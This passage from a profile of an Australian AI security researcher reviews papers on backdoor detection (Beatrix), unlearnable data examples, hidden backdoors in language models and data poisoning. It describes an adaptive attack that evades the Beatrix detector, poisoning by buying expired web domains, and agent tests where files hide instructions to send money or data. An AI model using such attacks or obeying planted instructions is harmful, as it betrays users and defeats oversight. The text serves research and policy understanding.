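The paper's headline result comes from models trained to recognise traffic signs. It measured how well detectors found the class an attacker had targeted, using F1, a score that falls when a detector misses infected classes or flags clean ones. Beatrix scored 91.1%, and SCAn, an earlier detector that relies on averages, scored 36.9%. The abstract presents SCAn's score as the best among existing methods, but the full results include another detector, MNTD, which scored 69.4%. MNTD only judges whether a whole model has a backdoor, so the comparison is not exact, but the abstract makes the gap look bigger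 than it was.

Beatrix did even better at checking single images, with F1 scores of 99.8% on traffic signs and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its main advantage is against the newer kind of attack, because it was only slightly better than SCAn at finding classes infected by older attacks with one shared trigger.

Beatrix was weaker on text. Ma and colleagues tested it on the 2021 attacks, at a setting that falsely flags 5% of clean comments. It caught 89.8% of comments with lookalike letters and 75.2% of those with generated sentences. Suppose a website gets 100,000 comments, and 100 of them contain a generated trigger. Beatrix would catch about 75 of them but also flag nearly 5,000 innocent comments, so only about one in 68 flagged comments would contain a trigger. A website could use it to choose comments for closer inspection, but could not simply delete whatever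 it flags.

The Beatrix paper also describes an attack on Beatrix itself. The attacker controls the training process and trains the model so that images with triggers produce Gram matrices like those of normal images. Against the strongest version that left the CIFAR-10 model usable, Beatrix caught only 14% of triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate. The paper notes that this version badly damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on clean images to 69.5%.

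A milder version of the attack is more worrying, because the model kept 89.8% accuracy and the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time, yet Beatrix caught only 51.7% of the triggered images at the same false alarm rate. The Beatrix paper calls the loss of detection at such settings slight, but almost half the triggered images go undetected, and the attacker gives up less than five points of accuracy. *RAI4IoE* later criticised most defences for working against only one kind of attack. Beatrix covers more kinds than its predecessors, but an attacker who plans for it can still often evade detection.

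### Data altered to protect its owner

Data owners may also tamper with their own data, altering it slightly so that a model trained on it without permission learns little of use. Data altered in this way are called unlearnable examples. An owner might add a faint pattern to every picture of a cat and a different one to every picture of a dog. A model trained on these pictures learns to recognise the patterns, and then does badly on ordinary photographs. As with a backdoor, the model learns a shortcut, but here the aim is to make the whole model useless.

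Earlier methods of making data unlearnable had no proof that they would keep working, and Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) found in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* that one of them was easy to undo. A model trained on pictures protected by that method was right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among its ten classes. After more training on just 5–10% of the original clean pictures, its accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

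They wanted a mathematical limit on how well an unauthorised model could do. The owner first trains a test network on the protected pictures. Next, the owner makes 1,000 copies of it, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and measures their accuracy on clean pictures. One of the highest scores becomes the limit. The theorem tells the owner which score to use:

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ).

Here q is how confident the owner wants to be, σ is the size of the noise, and η is how far the centre of the noise may move from the test network. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If q is 90%, η is 1 and σ is 0.8, then q̄ is about 99.4%. The owner therefore sets the limit at roughly the sixth-highest of the 1,000 scores, or at a higher one to allow for chance. If the noise is centred anywhere within η of the test network, a network drawn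 at random from it has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the limit.

On CIFAR-10, the limit at these settings was 13.7% for their best version and 15.2% for the comparison method. The researchers adjusted the published figures slightly to make the methods comparable, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than as exact limits.

The guarantee depends only on where the other party's trained parameters lie, not on how it trained them. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting points and found that the networks' parameters differed little compared with the noise. They take this as evidence that ordinary retraining falls within the guarantee. The evidence is reasonable but not proof, because training searches for parameters that work well, while the theorem is about parameters picked at random. A network with a different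 design needs its own certificate. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the larger changes caused by methods such as adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately difficult inputs.

A trainer who can get enough clean pictures of the same kind can still exceed the 13.7% limit. In the paper's own test, more training on 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 11.6% to 72.4%. With the older protection, accuracy reached 78.6%, so the new method helped only a little. Some of the recovered accuracy must come from the clean pictures themselves, which would be useful to any model.

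The method also works only if most of the training data is protected. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a few protected pictures won't spoil a dataset for its authorised users, but it is a drawback for an artist whose work makes up a tiny part of a huge collection. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes a different method that did have an effect in mixed data. A model trained on half of the original pictures reached 91.2% accuracy, and adding protected pictures reduced this to 69.7%. A trainer who noticed the drop would do best to leave the protected pictures out, which is what the pictures' owner wants.

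Wang presented the research at NDSS in 2025, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to his CSIRO staff profile, *Derek Wang*. In his slides, Wang (2025) listed wider coverage, tighter limits and faster calculation as things to improve.

CSIRO was more confident in its announcement, *New research could block AI learning from your online content*, which AIhub (2025) republished that August. It promised a mathematical guarantee that holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts". That is too broad, given how much accuracy the authors recovered with clean pictures. The announcement also suggests that social media users could protect their photos from deepfakes, but deepfakes come from models that generate images, and the paper's main experiments were on models that classify them. The only scientist quoted is Wang, the paper's first author. Xue was the second author,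 but CSIRO worded the guarantee, so it doesn't show how he would describe it.

### What the papers show about Xue's views

The three papers show which threats Xue thinks are worth studying. Over several years and with different first authors, he has worked on poisoning as an attack, as something to detect and as a way to protect data, so he clearly has a lasting interest in it.

The experiments don't show how likely or how serious Xue thinks these threats are. Li and colleagues call their attacks a "serious threat", but seven authors share that wording, and their experiments measure what an attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. Ma and colleagues say they gave their attacker wide freedom to poison the data to study the worst case for the defender, which a researcher can have good reasons to prepare for while thinking it unlikely.

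## Students, collaborators and Australian responsible AI programmes

Xue is rarely the first author of his papers on backdoors and poisoning, but co-authorship alone doesn't show that the first authors were his students. Confirming that would require a thesis record or a list of students from the supervisor or the university. Neither Xue's CV nor his old University of Adelaide staff entry, *Dr Jason Xue*, lists any students. The staff entry lists 46 papers up to March 2022, including one on malware that won a best student paper award in 2022. Its first author, Hamish Spencer, was probably a student, but the entry doesn't name a supervisor.

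### Shaofeng Li and Benjamin Zi Hao Zhao

When Shaofeng Li and colleagues published their study of hidden backdoors in 2021, Li was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xue was at Adelaide. Zhao, the fourth author, was affiliated with both the University of New South Wales and Data61.

There is no record of who supervised Li. The most likely supervisor is Haojin Zhu, who worked at the same university and was the paper's corresponding author. The computer science bibliography dblp lists nine works that Li (indexed as *Shaofeng Li 0001*) and Xue published together between 2021 and 2025, and Zhu co-authored eight of them. Xue had published with Zhu since 2016 and spent part of 2017 at Shanghai Jiao Tong as a visiting doctoral student. Xue probably came to work with Li through Zhu, as an outside collaborator.

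Li has since worked at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and at Southeast University in Nanjing, which is probably his current employer. In 2024 he published a book on backdoor attacks with Zhu and two others. His work with Xue has moved on from the older language models of the 2021 study. In 2024 they published an attack that disrupts a model by changing a single bit in the code that runs it, and in 2025 they published a paper on Trojans hidden in add-ons for large language models. Tian Dong, another author of the 2021 study, led the work on add-ons.

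Li also publishes on AI security without Xue. According to dblp, one of his 2025 papers is about poisoning a shared model to extract private data from the updates that devices send. This attack combines two of the threats in *RAI4IoE*.

Zhao's connection with Xue probably began at Macquarie University's cyber security hub, where Xue was a postdoctoral fellow from 2018 to 2019. In 2019 the two wrote a paper with Dali Kaafar, who later worked with Zhao at the hub. Macquarie's undated notice *What's new at the Hub!* announced that Zhao had become a postdoctoral fellow there after "many years" with the team. His job was to find quicker ways to sort malware threats, in a project with Data61, the University of Newcastle and Australia's defence science agency. Nothing shows who supervised his doctorate, but someone at the hub is a better guess than Xue because Zhao had been with the team so long.

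Besides the hidden backdoor study, dblp's *Benjamin Zi Hao Zhao* lists several other papers by Zhao and Xue on attacks against machine learning, including two from 2021. One is about poisoning linear regression, a simple statistical method for predicting numbers. The other, *Oriole*, describes a way to defeat Fawkes, a tool that alters people's photos so that face recognition models learn the wrong thing from them. Xue had helped to break one form of protective tampering three years before he worked on unlearnable examples, which may be part of the reason he looked for a mathematical guarantee in the later paper.

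Zhao's recent work covers both AI and malware. His publication list, *Benjamin Zi Hao Zhao*, includes a 2025 study of security weaknesses in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes. It also includes research on removing data about particular objects from a trained model, and on whether people without training can help analyse malware.

### Ruoxi Sun, Hua Ma and Derek Wang

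Ruoxi Sun, first author on the COVID-19 app study, is the only person here whom Xue may well have supervised. Sun was a doctoral student in Adelaide's School of Computer Science while Xue was a lecturer there. Xue's Adelaide entry lists eight papers they co-wrote by early 2022. They wrote one of these, a 2020 paper on automatic privacy policy generators, without other co-authors, as students and supervisors often do.

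But the only supervisor on record is Tim Chen, who lists Sun among his former students, with a PhD in 2023. Chen's list doesn't show whether he was the principal supervisor or shared the job. Xue left for Data61 the year before Sun finished, so Chen may have taken over from him, or the two may have supervised Sun together. Until there is a thesis record or a statement from one of them, Sun is best described as Xue's frequent co-author.

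Sun followed Xue to Data61, and Researchr's *Ruoxi Sun* lists him as a research fellow there. His early work was mostly on phone apps and connected devices, but his publication list, *Ruoxi Sun*, shows that he has turned towards machine learning. In 2025 he published on differential privacy, on making the fine-tuning of language models more secure, and on a filter that removes an attacker's changes from images of faces.

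Hua Ma also studied for a doctorate at Adelaide before moving to Data61. CSIRO's staff page, which still lists Sun as a PhD candidate, describes Ma as a postdoctoral fellow in Sydney with interests in machine learning security and optimisation. There is no record of who supervised her, and she is not listed as an author on any of the 46 papers in Xue's Adelaide entry. Her time at Adelaide is therefore not evidence that he taught her, though they may have worked together since.

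She is a different person from Wanlun Ma, the first author of the Beatrix paper on detecting backdoors. The thesis record for Ma (2024), at Swinburne University of Technology, lists one supervisor, Yang Xiang, also the last author of the Beatrix paper. The thesis covers backdoor detection, the privacy of training data, and ways to stop others from using personal data without permission.

However, thesis records do not include informal help. Derek Wang of Data61 counts Wanlun Ma among the students he has supervised or mentored, although the thesis record lists only Xiang. Xue may have helped some of his younger co-authors in the same way.

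Wang did his doctorate jointly at Data61 and Swinburne and has no Adelaide degree. By 2020, two years before Xue took charge of AI Security, he was a postdoctoral fellow at Data61. He and Xue both work in the team that Seyit Camtepe leads. CSIRO's *Dr Derek Wang* page lists 16 key publications. Xue co-wrote nine of the eleven dated 2023 or later and none of the five earlier ones. So they seem to have started collaborating when Xue arrived, and Wang is now one of his closest research partners.

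Wang is a senior research scientist and leads the AI security work in two Cyber Security CRC projects. One continues the research on unlearnable examples and is about controlling whether models can learn from a given dataset. The other is about trustworthy AI agents for "blue teams", the staff who defend an organisation's network. In a related 2025 paper, Wang, Kristen Moore, Xue and others offer a mathematical guarantee of how well agents that learn by trial and error will perform under attack.

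### The Responsible AI Research Centre and the energy grant

Xue kept a connection with Adelaide after moving to Data61. Since 2024 he has held an adjunct post, alongside his main job, at the Responsible AI Research Centre, which CSIRO and the University of Adelaide founded in partnership with the South Australian Government. CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* (2024) announced its launch on 9 December that year. The university has since merged into the new Adelaide University, which runs the centre with CSIRO.

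The founders initially put in A$20 million. The university contributed half and the state government A$5 million, according to InnovationAus' *$20m AI research centre set up in South Australia*. That leaves A$5 million in cash from CSIRO, which also promised A$5 million in staff time or other support.

Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* describes the centre's purpose as ensuring that people develop and use AI "in ways that benefit society", with attention to fairness, transparency and privacy. The first of its four initial research themes was misinformation, including ways to trace content to trusted sources. The South Australian Department of State Development's *Groundbreaking research centre launched to support safe adoption of AI tech* lists two others: AI that recognises the limits of its own knowledge, and AI that understands cause and effect well enough to explain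 what it does.

Uncertainty and explanation also appear in *RAI4IoE*, as ways to notice that a model has gone wrong or that someone has tampered with it. The centre, by contrast, says it is interested in uncertainty as a way to reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that models make with confidence. Xue's background would suit either purpose, but his CV gives only the title of his post, so we can't tell how much time he spends at the centre or whether he helped choose its themes.

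The energy project is a partnership between Georgia Tech, Monash University and CSIRO. It belongs to a funding programme on "responsible and equitable AI" that CSIRO runs with the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Each project needs researchers from both countries, and the programme also aims to support CSIRO's priorities and make collaboration between the two countries' researchers easier. In 2023 the two agencies invested A$9.6 million in six projects, though CSIRO doesn't give the split. The other five include work on infectious disease forecasting, crisis response and climate change.

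The programme's terms may help to explain why *RAI4IoE* gives as much weight to equal access to the energy market as to protecting the electricity network from attack. The programme was funding "equitable" AI in the same year as the paper. Xue and his co-authors may well have believed in both aims, but a research plan usually also reflects what a funder has asked for.

The grant's results are harder to find. *RAI4IoE* came out in 2023, before the grant's listed start in 2024, so it is a plan for the work rather than a result of it. CSIRO's page on the programme lists no publications from any of the six projects. Some of Xue's later papers on privacy or robustness may come from the grant, but without a funding acknowledgement, a shared topic isn't enough to show that they do.

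His role in the grant is also unclear. The Adelaide entry gives his role in each of five earlier grants. He led only one, which came from a university COVID-19 fund. His current CV leaves out these roles. CSIRO has named Surya Nepal and Ling Liu as the energy project's leaders, so Xue was probably one of several investigators.

### Whether Australian guidance draws on his research

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on AI supply chains for organisations that build or buy AI systems. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) covers poisoned data and models with hidden triggers, along with more ordinary risks such as malware in downloaded files. It cites 2025 research in which about 25% of organisations had suffered data poisoning, though that figure can only include attacks that were noticed.

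Some of the advice would do little against the attacker in Xue's 2021 study, who plants poisoned text on websites. The guidance recommends checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed since publication. The agency admits that a checksum cannot detect tampering before publication, which is when this attacker acts. The guidance also recommends training several models on different data and comparing their answers. That could expose a backdoor, but only if a test input contained the trigger.

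The guidance doesn't name Xue or any of his papers. It classifies attacks using a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the taxonomy, also co-wrote the 2021 paper on poisoning linear regression with Xue and Zhao. Xue's work could have reached the Australian guidance that way, but a shared co-author is weak evidence that it did.

In *Poison the Well*, a report written two years earlier for the Cyber Security CRC, Falk and Brown urged Australian policymakers to take data poisoning seriously. They wanted more oversight of training data and more money for research on defences. They also suggested that someone might bribe the low-paid workers who label data, but acknowledged that there was no evidence of this happening. They too used the NIST taxonomy, but they didn't mention Xue in the text or footnotes. Lack of contact doesn't easily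 explain the omission, because Xue had colleagues with close ties to the CRC, including Nepal, a former deputy research director there.

Their main technical example came from researchers at Google, Nvidia, Robust Intelligence and ETH Zurich. Many large image collections are lists of web links, so anyone who buys an abandoned web domain on the list can choose what the next developer downloads from it. The researchers found that US$60 would buy enough domains to plant images of their choice. Xue and his co-authors had assumed in their 2021 study that an attacker could plant images. A policymaker who wants to know whether the threat is practical would probably find the price of a real attack more persuasive than that assumption.

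Falk and Brown, like the Signals Directorate, share Xue's concerns, but this does not show that he influenced them. Many other researchers had written about poisoning and backdoors by 2023, so someone could have written either document without reading his work.

Xue was also absent from an international test of AI agents in which several of his colleagues took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes work by government bodies from Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and elsewhere to improve the way they test agents. Half of the exercise dealt with cybersecurity, and the other half used 158 tasks, in nine languages, about fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

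Some of these tasks were close to Xue's field. An agent got a harmless request, such as reading a file, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The agent failed if it carried out the hidden instruction or refused the original request. As with a backdoor, the attacker plants text to change what the system does, but here the text works as an instruction and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model's training.

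The contributors include Sharif Abuadbba, Seung Jang, Bushra Sabir and Bo Yan, who all appear on CSIRO's cybersecurity staff page and belong to the Distributed Systems Security team, which Abuadbba leads. Xue, who works in Camtepe's team, is not a contributor. The most likely explanation is that CSIRO gave the job to Abuadbba's team. If so, Xue's absence is not evidence of his level of interest in testing agents.
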